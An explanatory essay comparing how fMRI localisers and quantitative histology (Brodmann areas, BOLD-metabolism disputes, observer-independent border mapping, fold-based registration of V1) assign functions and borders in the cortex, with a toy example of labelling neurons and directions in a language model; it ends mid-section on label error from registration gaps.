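# Functional localisation compared with histology, in the brain and in neural networks

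## Brain areas, brain scans and the parts of a neural network

Functional localisation means assigning a function to one part of a brain or artificial neural network because that part is active when the function is in use. For example, a researcher might call a spot on the underside of the brain a face area because it responds more to faces than to houses when a volunteer looks at photographs in a scanner. Similarly, someone might label a single neuron in a language model (a neural network that predicts text) the contract neuron because it fires on legal contracts and on little else. Both people infer what a part does from when it is active. They may be right, but it is difficult to know what evidence would show that they were wrong.

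Anatomists divided up the cortex long before anyone could scan it. They cut dead brains into thin sections, stained the cells and drew borders where the pattern of cells changed. This work, called histology, does not depend on what the tissue was doing in life, so it can serve as ground truth (an independent standard) for checking some of the localisations that a scan suggests. Researchers who study neural networks rarely have a comparable standard.

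### Cortical areas and Brodmann's map

The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet of grey matter, a few millimetres thick, that covers the two hemispheres of the brain. A cortical area is a patch of this sheet that differs from its neighbours in structure, connections or function. Most of the sheet has six layers, but their thickness and the packing of their cells vary from place to place, and in some areas a layer is missing or indistinct. The German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann used these differences to divide the cortex into areas. He stained cell bodies and compared their arrangement, density and size across the layers, which together are called the cytoarchitecture of the cortex. His map, published in 1909, numbers the areas from 1 to 52, and neuroscientists still use these numbers.

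Brodmann defined his areas from cells alone, but several of them match functions that other people established by other means. Area 17 is the primary visual cortex, area 4 is the primary motor cortex, and areas 41 and 42 correspond closely to the auditory cortex. This match is a large part of why histology became the standard for borders. The other reason is that a border in stained tissue does not depend on what task the person was doing or how alert they were. A functional scan can place a response only roughly in a Brodmann area, because the borders in an individual brain are visible only under a microscope.

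Brodmann's 1909 map of the human cortex is less reliable than its fame suggests. Gerhardt von Bonin and Percival Bailey, who mapped the macaque cortex, complained that Brodmann never published the data behind it, and they used a rival scheme from 1925 instead. Later anatomists subdivided many of its areas. Histology can therefore serve as the standard only when someone has examined the tissue and located the border in it, since an area number copied from a textbook drawing is much weaker evidence.

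### How blood oxygenation becomes a map

Researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to infer the activity of neurons from changes in the oxygenation of nearby blood. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, is strongly paramagnetic once it has given up its oxygen. It then distorts the magnetic field around it, which weakens the scanner's signal. Oxygenated haemoglobin does not have this effect. *Advances in High-Field BOLD fMRI* (2011) recounts that Ogawa and colleagues described the resulting contrast in a rat brain in 1990. They soon named it BOLD, for blood-oxygenation-level-dependent.

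Neurons that become more active burn more oxygen, which on its own would leave more deoxygenated haemoglobin in the veins and weaken the BOLD signal. But the vessels also widen, and the extra fresh blood flushes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, so the signal rises. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) cites classical measurements in sensory cortex in which the percentage rise in blood flow was two to four times the percentage rise in oxygen consumption. The usual reading of a scan, in which a brighter spot means more active neurons, depends on blood flow rising by more than oxygen consumption.

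The scanner divides the brain into voxels, the smallest volumes it measures, usually 2 to 3 mm on a side. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives an average of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of human cortex, or 320,000 in a 2 mm voxel and about 1.1 million in a 3 mm voxel. Density estimates vary considerably. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* (2025) uses about 16,000 per cubic millimetre, or some 430,000 in a 3 mm voxel. At either density, one voxel can contain two intermingled populations of neurons with quite different functions, both contributing to a single number.

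Researchers map brain activity by subtracting the signal in one condition from the signal in another. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* (2004) describes a simple design in which a person lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds and lies still again. The researchers compare the signal during the task with the signal at rest in each voxel, then colour the voxels where the difference passes a statistical threshold. A functional localiser compares two conditions chosen to differ in only one respect, such as faces and houses, and picks out the voxels that respond more to one of them. A voxel's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to that condition.

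The subtraction works only if an experimenter can add one mental process to a task without changing anything else. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion. In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2008) argues that the assumption is too often untenable at the psychological level and must fail at the neuronal level, because most brain processes are highly non-linear. Logothetis also reviews experiments in which physiologists recorded from electrodes in monkeys' visual systems during scans. The BOLD response followed the slow electrical fields around synapses more closely than it followed the firing of neurons, and in some cases it stayed at full strength after firing had stopped. A bright voxel may therefore mark an area that is receiving and processing input without increasing its output. Logothetis adds that arousal and attention may change the signal more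 than the stimulus does.

The layout of nearby blood vessels also affects how the BOLD signal relates to neural activity. *Simultaneous single-cell calcium imaging of neuronal population activity and brain-wide BOLD fMRI* (2026) describes recordings from individual neurons in awake mice during a scan. The activity of neurons close to a blood vessel was often negatively related to the local BOLD signal, while for neurons farther away the relationship varied and was often positive.

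### When the blood signal and oxygen use disagree

Epp and colleagues tested the standard reading directly. They scanned 40 people who did mental arithmetic and, for comparison, an easy task in which they judged whether the first letter in a row was a vowel. Besides BOLD, they estimated oxygen consumption in each voxel as a product:

oxygen consumption = share of oxygen extracted from the blood × blood flow × oxygen content of arterial blood

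In the regions where BOLD rose, the averages matched the standard account's predictions. The signal rose by 0.37 per cent, blood flow by 6.5 per cent and oxygen consumption by 3.1 per cent. In the regions where BOLD fell, the signal dropped by 0.26 per cent, but neither blood flow nor oxygen consumption changed significantly. In about 40 per cent of the single voxels with a significant BOLD change, however, oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction to the signal (31 per cent of voxels with a positive response and 66 per cent of those with a negative one).

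Such opposition is physically possible, and an older formula, the Davis model, shows how:

BOLD change = M × [1 − F^(α−β) × R^β]

Here F is blood flow during the task divided by blood flow at baseline, R is the same ratio for oxygen consumption, M is the largest signal change the tissue could produce, and α and β are constants that describe the vessels. Epp and colleagues took M = 5.5 per cent, α = 0.23 and β = 1.3 from earlier studies. If oxygen consumption rises by 23 per cent and blood flow by twice as much, 46 per cent, the formula gives a BOLD change of about +0.7 per cent. If blood flow rises by only 5 per cent instead, it gives −1.3 per cent. The tissue uses the same extra oxygen in both cases, but a researcher who looked only at BOLD would report activation in the first and deactivation in the second.

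This may happen in fewer than 40 per cent of responding voxels. Epp and colleagues classified each voxel by the sign of a group average, without first testing whether the average differed reliably from zero. Goltermann, Huth and Büchel (2026), in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, reanalysed the data from 38 of the 40 people. With the original criterion, they found opposite signs in about 35 per cent of voxels, close to the published figure. When they counted only voxels whose change in oxygen consumption was statistically significant across the group, most of the disagreement disappeared.

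| Change in oxygen consumption | BOLD rose | BOLD fell | All responding voxels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same direction as BOLD | 26.0% | 1.7% | 17.4% |
| Opposite direction | 0.4% | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| No significant change | 73.6% | 83.7% | 77.2% |

Huth had already found in a simulation that two signals that agree perfectly produce opposite signs in about 40 per cent of voxels when a moderate amount of noise is added. Epp and colleagues repeated their measurement in ten more people and again got 40 per cent, but a rate caused by noise would also repeat.

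In the public reviews that eLife published with the reanalysis, one reviewer pointed out that it cannot show whether the 77.2 per cent of voxels without a significant change reflect too little data or a true absence of metabolic change. If many voxels brighten with no change in metabolism, that would also be a problem for the standard reading. Another reviewer noted that Goltermann and colleagues calculated the oxygen changes differently from the original paper, whose method aimed to limit the build-up of error, and wondered whether this explained some of the unclassified voxels.

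The two analyses are closer on falling signals than the dispute suggests. Among the voxels that Goltermann and colleagues could classify, about nine in ten of those with a negative BOLD response showed a rise in oxygen consumption. Epp and colleagues examined voxels where the BOLD signal rose when people recalled events from their own lives and fell when the same people did arithmetic. Average oxygen consumption in those voxels rose in both tasks, by 3.5 and 1.7 per cent respectively.

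Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-evoked deactivations*, provide independent support from a different measurement. They used a radioactive tracer to measure glucose consumption in 22 older adults who pressed a button when they saw a checkerboard or completed word stems such as HOU. Glucose consumption generally rose in regions where BOLD rose, but it did not fall where BOLD fell, and typically rose there too. This is not a replication, because the study measured glucose rather than oxygen and the participants averaged 73 years of age.

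The 40 per cent figure is probably mostly noise. An increase in BOLD is a fair sign of increased metabolism wherever researchers have been able to check, but a decrease is a poor sign of reduced neural activity. This matters for localisers because they rely on the difference between two conditions. A voxel can qualify as face-selective because faces raised its signal or because houses lowered it, and only a rise is fair evidence of a change in metabolism. Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing each condition with a common baseline as well as with the other condition, and reporting both.

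### Neurons, directions and what activates them

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. In a common design, the neuron outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is called the neuron's activation. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and nobody decides what any particular neuron is for.

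For example, two neurons in the same layer, A and B, might receive the same two inputs. The first input is 1 if the text is a contract, the second is 1 if the text is in French, and each is otherwise 0. Neuron A has weights of 4 and 3, and neuron B has weights of 0 and 3. Four texts produce the following activations.

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
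| English contract | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| French recipe | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| French contract | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Activation-based attribution means assigning a function to part of a network based on which inputs activate it. An investigator who tries only the English texts sees neuron A's activation go from 0 to 4 and calls it the contract neuron. But A is also active on the French recipe, so the label doesn't fit.

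The last column distinguishes contracts from recipes better. It shows a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in one layer that an investigator treats as a single variable. This direction has weights of +1 for A and −1 for B, and its value is 4 for a contract and 0 for a recipe in either language. Results like this are one reason researchers often assign functions to directions as well as to single neurons.

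The example is easier to interpret than a real network because its two inputs are labelled, so anyone can work out from the weights what A computes. In a real language model, a neuron's inputs are mostly the activations of other unlabelled neurons, often thousands of them, whose own inputs come from other neurons, and so on back to the raw text. Reading the weights is therefore not enough to work out the neuron's function, even though every weight is available.

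With only these four texts, an investigator cannot tell a direction for contracts from one for legal vocabulary or long sentences, if the two contracts happen to have both. Comparing faces with houses has the same problem, since they also differ in more than one way. The table also doesn't show what later layers do with A and B. If every weight leading out of B is zero, B will still be active on French text and no other text, so the label "French neuron" will fit its activations perfectly, but deleting B will not change the network's output.

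Activity can be measured much better in a neural network than in the brain, though. An investigator can read the activation of every neuron exactly, on any input, as many times as necessary. These readings don't depend on blood flow, so the dispute over BOLD and oxygen doesn't arise.

### Unit, border and function

Someone who calls a patch of cortex "the face area" is claiming that the patch is a unit distinct from the tissue around it, that the unit has its border in a particular place, and that its job is to process faces. The evidence for each of these claims is different, but people tend to accept or reject all three together.

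Histology provides evidence about whether a unit, such as a brain area, exists and where its border lies. A stained section of area 17 shows a pattern of layers that differs from the neighbouring cortex and stops at a line. Staining does not show that the area handles vision. Physicians and physiologists learned that by studying patients with injuries and by using electrodes.

An fMRI response has roughly the opposite strengths. It provides evidence about function, though imperfect, because the experimenter controls what the person sees and does. It is much weaker evidence about borders, because raising the statistical threshold shrinks the coloured patch and lowering it enlarges the patch, while the tissue stays the same. A scan can even suggest a distinct unit where none exists. If responsiveness to faces rose and fell smoothly along the cortex, with no boundary anywhere, applying a threshold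 would still produce a patch with a clear edge.

The claim about function also rests on an assumption that no scanner can test. Logothetis points out that researchers commonly take the mind to consist of parts whose activity fMRI can study. If the mind has no such parts, there is nothing to map onto the brain, even if the brain's architecture is modular. If the mind does have them, researchers still have to find the right way to divide a capacity such as recognising a face into smaller operations, which Logothetis considers a problem for cognitive science, not imaging.

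In a neural network, the existence and limits of each neuron are known, because the program that runs the network lists every neuron and every weight. Directions are less straightforward. Even two neurons, A and B, have infinitely many weighted combinations, so anyone who singles out A − B has to argue that the network uses it and that it is more than a combination an observer found convenient. The larger gap, for neurons and directions alike, is in the evidence for function, because nothing confirms a label such as "contract neuron" the way a stained section confirms the border of area 17.

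When a brain scan and a stained section agree on where an area is, that is good evidence that the scan has found a real unit and placed it roughly correctly. The unit's function still has to be established by other means. This limits how much the comparison with the brain can help with neural networks, because a person who labels an artificial neuron already knows exactly where it is and needs evidence of what it does, on which histology has no bearing.

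## How histology draws the border of a cortical area

Brodmann and other early anatomists found the borders between cortical areas by eye. In the 1990s anatomists in Düsseldorf began to measure the pattern of cells instead, using a procedure they call observer-independent mapping. Many of the borders researchers now compare with brain scans come from this procedure, so its reliability limits how well histology can serve as a standard.

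### From a stained section to a density profile

In *Revised cytoarchitectonic mapping of the human premotor cortex identifies seven areas*, Ruland, Sigl and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to the premotor cortex, a strip of the frontal lobe that helps prepare movements. They mapped each area in ten brains from body donors. They fixed each brain, embedded it in paraffin, cut it into sections 20 μm (a fiftieth of a millimetre) thick, and stained every fifteenth section with silver, which darkens the cell bodies.

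A camera on a microscope photographs the stained cortex at about 1 μm per pixel. Software divides the image into squares 16 pixels wide and calculates each square's grey level index, the share of its area filled by cell bodies. In an example from *Cytoarchitectonical analysis and probabilistic mapping of two extrastriate areas*, an index of 20 per cent means that fibres, blood vessels and other material between the cells fill the other 80 per cent.

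An anatomist then traces two lines on the image, one between layers I and II and the other between layer VI and the white matter. The software draws evenly spaced paths from one line to the other and records the grey level index along each. Each path gives a profile, a curve that rises where cells are crowded and falls where they are sparse. Kujovic, Zilles and colleagues (2012), in *Cytoarchitectonic mapping of the human dorsal extrastriate cortex*, stretched every profile to the same length to compare thick cortex with thin.

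Ten numbers, or features, summarise the shape of a profile. Five describe the curve itself: its mean, the depth of its centre of gravity, its standard deviation, its skewness (how lopsided it is) and its kurtosis (how much of its spread comes from the extremes). The other five apply the same measures to the steepness of the curve, which reflects how abruptly one layer changes to the next.

### Measuring the difference between neighbours

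Single profiles are noisy because one large cell can produce a spike, so the software averages a block of adjacent profiles (12 to 24 in the study by Ruland and colleagues) and compares it with the block next to it. It then moves both blocks along the cortex and repeats the comparison. Schleicher, Amunts and colleagues (1998) explain in *An observer-independent cytoarchitectonic mapping of the human cortex using a stereological approach* that neighbouring blocks within a uniform area should be similar, and that the difference should peak when the two blocks lie on opposite sides of a border.

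The measure of difference is the Mahalanobis distance, D, which allows for how much the features vary within blocks and how they vary together:

D² = (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the lists of average feature values in the two blocks, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly it varies with each of the others. For two features, each expressed in units of its own standard deviation, the formula reduces to

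D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the differences between the blocks on the two features and r is the correlation between the features.

For example, denser profiles within an area might tend to have a deeper centre of gravity, with a correlation of 0.6 between average density and the centre's depth. The table compares two positions along the cortex, with 20 profiles in each block. Density rises by one standard deviation at both positions, but the centre moves deeper at one and towards the surface at the other.

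| Change between blocks | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Hotelling's T² | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denser, centre 1 SD deeper | 1.41 | 1.12 | 12.5 | 0.005 |
| Denser, centre 1 SD shallower | 1.41 | 2.24 | 50 | 0.0000002 |

The ordinary (Euclidean) distance is the same in both rows. The Mahalanobis distance is twice as large when the centre moves towards the surface, because density and depth rarely change in opposite directions within an area. Schleicher and colleagues found the Mahalanobis distance more sensitive than the Euclidean one in real sections of the occipital lobe.

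Hotelling's test converts the distance into a probability. Its statistic is

T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × D²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of profiles in the blocks, so here T² is ten times D². The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both blocks came from the same uniform area. Because the software runs the test at many positions, some would appear significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 positions and an overall threshold of 0.001, a single position has to reach 0.00001, and only the second row of the table does.

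These p-values are probably too small. Hotelling's test assumes that the profiles are independent samples, but neighbouring profiles run through adjacent tissue and are likely to resemble each other for that reason alone. Finding the same border in another section is better evidence than a very low p-value in a single section.

### Checking a border across block sizes and sections

Ruland and colleagues illustrate one section that runs from area 4a, part of the primary motor cortex, into a premotor area they call 6d1. Area 4a contains Betz cells, which are giant pyramidal neurons in layer V, and its layer VI is broader than that of 6d1. Along the 162 profiles in this section, the distance peaked at profile 76 with every block size from 16 to 24 profiles.

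The smallest blocks, of 12 to 15 profiles, did not give a significant peak there. This is unsurprising, because the software must estimate 55 variances and covariances for ten features, and two blocks of 12 provide only 24 profiles. Larger blocks give steadier estimates but can miss a narrow area.

Comparing block sizes also helps to distinguish an abrupt border from a gradual change. The procedure assumes that the layers are uniform within an area and change abruptly at its edge. If they changed gradually over a long stretch, two neighbouring blocks could still differ significantly, and the steepest part of the change might be mistaken for a border. Hotelling's test cannot exclude this, because it tests only whether two blocks differ. If the change is abrupt, the peak should stay in one place whatever the block size, while if it is gradual, the peak is more likely to move.

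Kujovic and colleagues accepted a border only if it appeared at comparable positions in neighbouring sections and was visible in the stained tissue. They analysed every sixtieth section, so the sections were 1.2 mm apart. In three successive ones, the border between two new visual areas that they named hOc3d and hOc4d appeared at profiles 38, 35 and 41. The border on the far side of hOc4d appeared at profiles 127, 145 and 161, a steady shift that would make sense if the border ran at an angle to the sections.

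### Sharp borders and gradual ones

Some borders are so clear that they hardly need statistics. *Regional variations in cell structure of the cerebral cortex* (Brodmann, 1909) and a later chapter of the same book distinguish sharp linear borders from subtle transitions. Passing from area 18 to area 17, the cells suddenly become denser through the whole depth of the cortex and layer IV splits into three. The rear border of area 4 is also sharp, because the Betz cells stop and a distinct layer IV appears.

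At the front border of area 4, by contrast, Betz cells thin out gradually into area 6, and Brodmann called the choice of a line there "purely subjective". Yet in at least one section, Ruland and colleagues located this border by measurement, at profile 76.

Brodmann had even more trouble with area 46, in the middle of the frontal lobe, and wrote that he could delimit it only "with uncertainty". *Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (1999) later compared this region in humans and macaques, and found that only a restricted portion of what anatomists had labelled area 46 in the monkey had the same cellular characteristics as human area 46.

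Brodmann's 1909 drawing does not show these differences in certainty. Bailey and von Bonin (1951) objected in *The Isocortex of Man* that a map that marks areas 17, 18 and 19 equally distinctly is misleading, because anybody can see the difference between 17 and 18, but the difference between 18 and 19 is tenuous. The drawing is also a schematic view of the surface, so it has no borders inside the folds, where about two thirds of the cortex lies. Brodmann wrote that many borders vary from person to person and often don't follow the folds, but neither his text nor the drawing provides systematic measurements of that variation.

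### Rival maps of the same cortex

Brodmann's contemporaries drew different maps. Alfred Campbell distinguished 17 areas in 1905, according to Triarhou's *Pre-Brodmann pioneers of cortical cytoarchitectonics II*. Brodmann's human map has 43 areas, numbered up to 52 with nine numbers skipped. In the large frontal region, Campbell recognised two areas and Brodmann recognised eight. Campbell also assigned the inferior frontal gyrus to a type of cortex without a layer IV, and Brodmann replied that Campbell had overlooked the layer.

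The anatomists had few brains with which to settle such disputes. Bailey and von Bonin reported that Campbell had examined three hemispheres completely and two in part, and that Constantin von Economo and Georg Koskinas, whose 1925 atlas became a standard reference, had evidently used three brains. Bailey and von Bonin based their map on a single, exceptionally well-preserved brain.

Researchers still disagree about how to divide parts of the cortex, such as area 6. Grafton Elliot Smith divided it in two in 1907. Brodmann admitted that its structure changed gradually from top to bottom but saw no conclusive reason to divide it. Ruland and colleagues now find seven areas in its lateral part. Other teams have found four from the insulating sheaths of nerve fibres, six by analogy with the macaque, and either four or seven from MRI scans.

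Maps with the same number of areas can still disagree about where those areas are. Matthew Glasser and colleagues published the MRI map with seven premotor areas in 2016. Ruland and colleagues measured how well those areas matched their own, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Glasser's frontal eye field, which helps move the eyes, matched best with area 6v1, but the correlation was only 0.06 in the left hemisphere and 0.20 in the right. Another eye-movement area had correlations of 0.41 and 0.44 with area 6v2.

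Physiology gives some support to the seven areas of Ruland and colleagues. When they compared the areas by profile shape, the areas fell into an upper group of three and a lower group of four. Physiologists had already divided the premotor cortex of monkeys into upper and lower parts with different functions.

### Lashley and Clark's criticism

In *The cytoarchitecture of the cerebral cortex of ateles* (1946), the psychologist Karl Lashley and the anatomist George Clark tested the classical method by independently dividing the spider monkey's cortex into areas, using the same set of brain sections. Their results were very different, as Sereno (1996) recounts in *Notes on Cortical Areas in Mammals*, and they concluded that mammals have only about ten cortical areas. They wrote that unless anatomists stated their criteria clearly and others could verify them, maps of the cortex "represent little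 more than the whim of the individual student".

The criticism was persuasive, perhaps too much so. Scepticism about borders could bias an anatomist, just as belief in them could. Bailey and von Bonin quoted the criticism with approval and drew a map with few divisions. Sereno points out that their summary diagram blurs even the border of the primary visual cortex, which is very sharp under the microscope.

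Anatomists responded by making borders measurable. *Cortical layers* (Palomero-Gallagher and Zilles, 2017) describes quantitative mapping as an answer to the complaint that nobody could reproduce the older maps. The method meets the demand for explicit criteria, because anyone with the images can recalculate the features, the distances and the p-values. In the sections that Schleicher and colleagues analysed, the calculation confirmed the borders they had drawn by eye and revealed others they had missed.

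Despite its name, the "observer-independent" method still depends partly on a trained eye. An anatomist chooses the region to analyse and traces the top and bottom of the cortex, and in the study by Kujovic and colleagues could reject any border that was not visible. Earlier maps can also guide the search. In *Receptor architecture shapes the regional organization of the macaque cingulate cortex*, the anatomists first looked for areas that previous publications had described, and only then ran the statistics. These steps probably prevent many false borders, since a slanted cut through a fold can change the apparent thickness of the layers within a single area.

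Two studies placed the front edge of area 6 in different positions, even though both used explicit statistical criteria to find borders. In 2004, Stefan Geyer mapped the area in ten brains with an observer-independent method and placed its front limit at y = 0, where y is the distance in millimetres along the front-to-back axis of a standard brain. Ruland and colleagues, also using ten brains, found that it reached y = 15, and y = 17 in some. Different conventions for the origin of the coordinates could explain a few millimetres of this difference, but hardly fifteen.

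Lashley and Clark's own test, in which two teams map the same sections without seeing each other's work, would be more informative. Neither Ruland and colleagues nor Kujovic and colleagues include such a comparison in the methods they describe. Quantitative histology is good evidence for sharp borders, and for gradual ones that recur across block sizes, sections and brains, but it is weaker evidence about how many areas a gradually changing region contains.

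### When the cells show no border

The choice of stain also matters. Palomero-Gallagher and Zilles measured 17 kinds of receptor, the molecules on which chemical signals between neurons act, in eight cortical areas. The layers with the most receptors rarely lined up with the layers of cell bodies. Most kinds of receptor were densest in the upper layers, where synapses were also densest. Receptors can also suggest divisions within an area, and anatomists have used them to separate the lower part of area 44, in Broca's region, from the rest.

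This makes a missing border hard to interpret. A histological border is good evidence that two pieces of cortex differ, but its absence is much weaker evidence that they are the same. On their MRI map, Glasser and colleagues placed an area that responds to language, 55b, between the two eye-movement areas. Ruland and colleagues think 55b may correspond to the upper part of their area 6v2, but they found no change in the cells that would separate that part from the rest of 6v2. The MRI border may be wrong, or it may mark a difference in connections or function that is not visible in the cell bodies.

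Sereno therefore recommends defining a sensory area by several criteria together: its microscopic structure, its connections, how it maps the eye, skin or ear, and how its neurons respond. Brodmann's area 19, for example, is a single area on his 1909 map, but physiologists working with monkeys found that it contained several visual areas. *Pioneers of modern brain research* gives a current estimate of about 200 areas in the human cortex and lists area 19 among the Brodmann areas that are not meaningful functional units.

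### How Brodmann numbers reached the brain scan

Despite these problems, reports of brain scans are full of Brodmann numbers. Most of them come from an atlas that Jean Talairach and Pierre Tournoux published in 1988. The atlas gives every point in the brain three coordinates, which measure how far it is to the left or right of a fixed origin, in front of or behind it, and above or below it. Talairach and Tournoux drew the atlas from one brain. They did not stain its cells, but estimated the positions of Brodmann's areas by comparing the brain with the 1909 drawing. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* describes the result as a three-dimensional version of Brodmann's map that researchers at first adopted provisionally for locating activity.

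To label a scan, researchers then stretched and shifted the image of a volunteer's brain to fit the atlas, read off the coordinates of the strongest response, and looked up the Brodmann number at that point. Later, software looked up the number. The published number seemed to indicate what kind of cortex had responded, although nobody had examined the cells in either the volunteer's brain or the brain on which the atlas was based.

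Uylings and colleagues, in *Consequences of large interindividual variability for human brain atlases* (2005), argued that this practice was inappropriate. They reviewed microscopic studies of the visual and prefrontal cortex and found that the same area lay in quite different places in different people, even after correcting for the size and shape of the brain. The same coordinate can therefore fall in one area in one person and in a neighbouring area in another. Uylings and colleagues warned that wrong labels could lead to wrong hypotheses about which brain systems support a function or fail in a disorder. Grazyna Rajkowska and Patricia Goldman-Rakic had raised the problem in 1995, after comparing the positions of areas 9 and 46 in different brains with the Talairach coordinates.

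The frontal eye field shows how a functional region can be given the wrong histological label. Researchers had assigned it sometimes to area 6, which belongs to the premotor cortex, and sometimes to area 8, which belongs to the prefrontal cortex and has a different cell structure. Ruland and colleagues compared the left-hemisphere coordinates from 30 functional studies with their maps. The coordinates spanned 25 mm from front to back. They counted a coordinate as inside an area if the area was present there in at least a fifth of the examined brains. Twenty-three coordinates fell inside premotor areas, none inside prefrontal areas, and seven outside all mapped areas.

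This supports placing the frontal eye field in area 6 rather than area 8. Ruland and colleagues identify it specifically with 6v1, but their count supports that less clearly. Eleven coordinates lay within 6d1, eight within 6v1 and seven within 6d3, with some in more than one area because the maps overlap. The coordinates and the borders also come from different people's brains, so the result depends on how accurately a border carries over from one brain to another.

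### Area 10 and its looser names

Area 10 lies at the very front of the brain. Brodmann described it as covering roughly the front quarter of the superior and middle frontal gyri, two of the long ridges on the outer surface of the frontal lobe. One groove marks part of its lower inner edge fairly precisely, but elsewhere its limits are approximate. Anatomists can distinguish it from its neighbours under a microscope by differences in their layers. For example, area 9 has a more prominent layer II than area 10, and area 11 has a thinner layer IV.

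An ordinary fMRI scan cannot detect such details, because a single voxel spans several layers. Many researchers who use scans have therefore stopped claiming to have found area 10 and refer to frontopolar, rostral prefrontal or anterior prefrontal cortex instead. These names specify only a position at the front of the frontal lobe, which a scan can establish, and not the kinds of cells found there.

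Looser names, such as "anterior prefrontal cortex", claim less but are less precise. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often equate the frontal pole with area 10. The two overlap only partly, because the pole includes part of area 9, and area 10 extends beyond the pole onto the lower inner surface of the hemisphere. Two studies of "anterior prefrontal cortex" may therefore concern different tissue. Anatomists have also used that name for four newly identified areas next to the frontal pole.

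Anatomists have not agreed on the extent of area 10 either. Chau and colleagues describe early maps that largely confined it to the tip of the frontal lobe and a later one that extended it further back on the inner surface and divided it. This disagreement led Sebastian Bludau and colleagues to apply the observer-independent method, which separated the frontal pole into a lateral area and a medial one. Other teams used scans to group parts of the living cortex by their connections and found a similar division. Because the teams used unrelated measurements, their agreement is good evidence that the two halves of the pole differ. However, it doesn't show where the border runs in a particular volunteer, so the looser name is still the right one for a response near the middle of the pole.

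## Visual areas V1 and V5: carrying borders over to living brains

The most direct way to check an fMRI scan against histology would be to scan a living person and later section the same brain. Researchers can rarely do this, because the brain can be sectioned only after the person dies. Instead, they find borders in the brains of body donors and carry them over to living volunteers by registration, which aligns different brains to a common space. If the scan and the border then disagree, the scan may be wrong, or registration may have misplaced the border.

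This problem is more serious for some areas than for others. V1, the primary visual cortex (Brodmann's area 17), is close to the best case, while V5, a small area that responds to movement and lies towards the side of the brain, is harder.

### Aligning brains by their folds

The older method, volume registration, treats the brain as a solid block and ignores that the cortex is a folded sheet. Researchers used it to fit scans to the Talairach atlas. Two points on opposite banks of a fold may be a few millimetres apart in the block but several centimetres apart along the sheet.

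*Accurate prediction of V1 location from cortical folds* (Hinds, Rajendran and colleagues, 2008) describes fold-based registration, which works on the cortical sheet itself. Software finds the boundary between grey and white matter in an MRI scan and covers it with a mesh. It then inflates the mesh and records how far each point moves. Points deep in a fold move outwards and points on a ridge move inwards, so the distances capture the pattern of the main folds. The software then maps the mesh onto a sphere and slides its points until the folds line up with an average pattern.

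With enough stretching, almost any two patterns would match, so the software looks for the arrangement with the lowest total cost. Leaving out a term that prevents the sheet from folding over itself, the cost is

J = J(folds) + λ₁ × J(area) + λ₂ × J(distance)

The first term measures how much the folds still differ. The other two measure how much the sliding has changed areas and distances on the sheet. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the software penalises those changes.

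Once the brains are aligned, researchers can make a probability map, which gives the share of brains in which an area covers each point. If a point lies in V1 in seven brains out of ten, its value is 70 per cent. With perfect alignment every value would be 0 or 100 per cent, so a wide band of intermediate values suggests that the area's position varies or that the alignment is poor.

Hinds and colleagues traced V1 in 20 hemispheres from dead brains, using MRI with voxels about 0.2 mm wide. After registration, the region that all ten left hemispheres shared was 71 per cent as large as the average V1, compared with 58.5 per cent for the right hemispheres. Two earlier maps, made from other brains by volume registration, had reached only 18 and 0.13 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team chose the weights that aligned V1 best. With the software's usual weights,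 the overlap was still 52 per cent on the left and 47 per cent on the right.

### How far apart the borders lie

Fischl, Rajendran and colleagues (2008), in *Cortical Folding Patterns and Predicting Cytoarchitecture*, tested how well the brain's folds predict borders that anatomists had found in stained tissue. In ten post-mortem brains, they studied eight areas: the visual areas 17 and 18, area 2 (which processes touch and body position), the motor areas 4a and 4p, the premotor area 6, and areas 44 and 45, which form Broca's region. They had data for 4a, 4p and 6 from only eight of the brains.

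They carried each person's borders over to every other person's cortex and measured the gap that remained:

distance from A to B = (1/n) × Σ (distance from aᵢ to the nearest point on B's border)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the points along person A's border. A gap in millimetres is easier to compare between areas than a percentage of overlap, which depends on the area's size. Two outlines that are 2 mm out of line share 80 per cent of the width of a 10 mm strip, but 95 per cent of the width of a 40 mm strip.

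The median distance for V1 was about 2.7 mm in both hemispheres. The medians for the four areas the team counted as primary (17, 4a, 4p and 2) averaged about 3.7 mm. The distance for areas 44 and 45 rose to 7 mm in the left hemisphere and 9 mm in the right. Across the eight areas, all the brains matched at more than seven times as many locations in the fold-based maps as in maps made by volume registration.

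V1's advantage may come partly from the settings, because Fischl and colleagues used weights that had worked best for V1 in a separate set of brains and did not adjust them for any other area. The border between areas 44 and 45 is also much subtler than the edge of V1, so some of the 7 or 9 mm may be error in the histology. The team argues that observer-independent mapping excludes this kind of bias, but gradual borders are harder to place even with this method. These effects probably don't explain the whole difference, since the folds vary more in the frontal lobe than around V1.

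### What a few millimetres do to a label

If a volunteer's response lies 5 mm inside an area's border on the map, the label is wrong when the volunteer's own border lies more than 5 mm further in than the map's. The median distances alone are not enough to calculate how often this happens, because it depends on how the errors are distributed.

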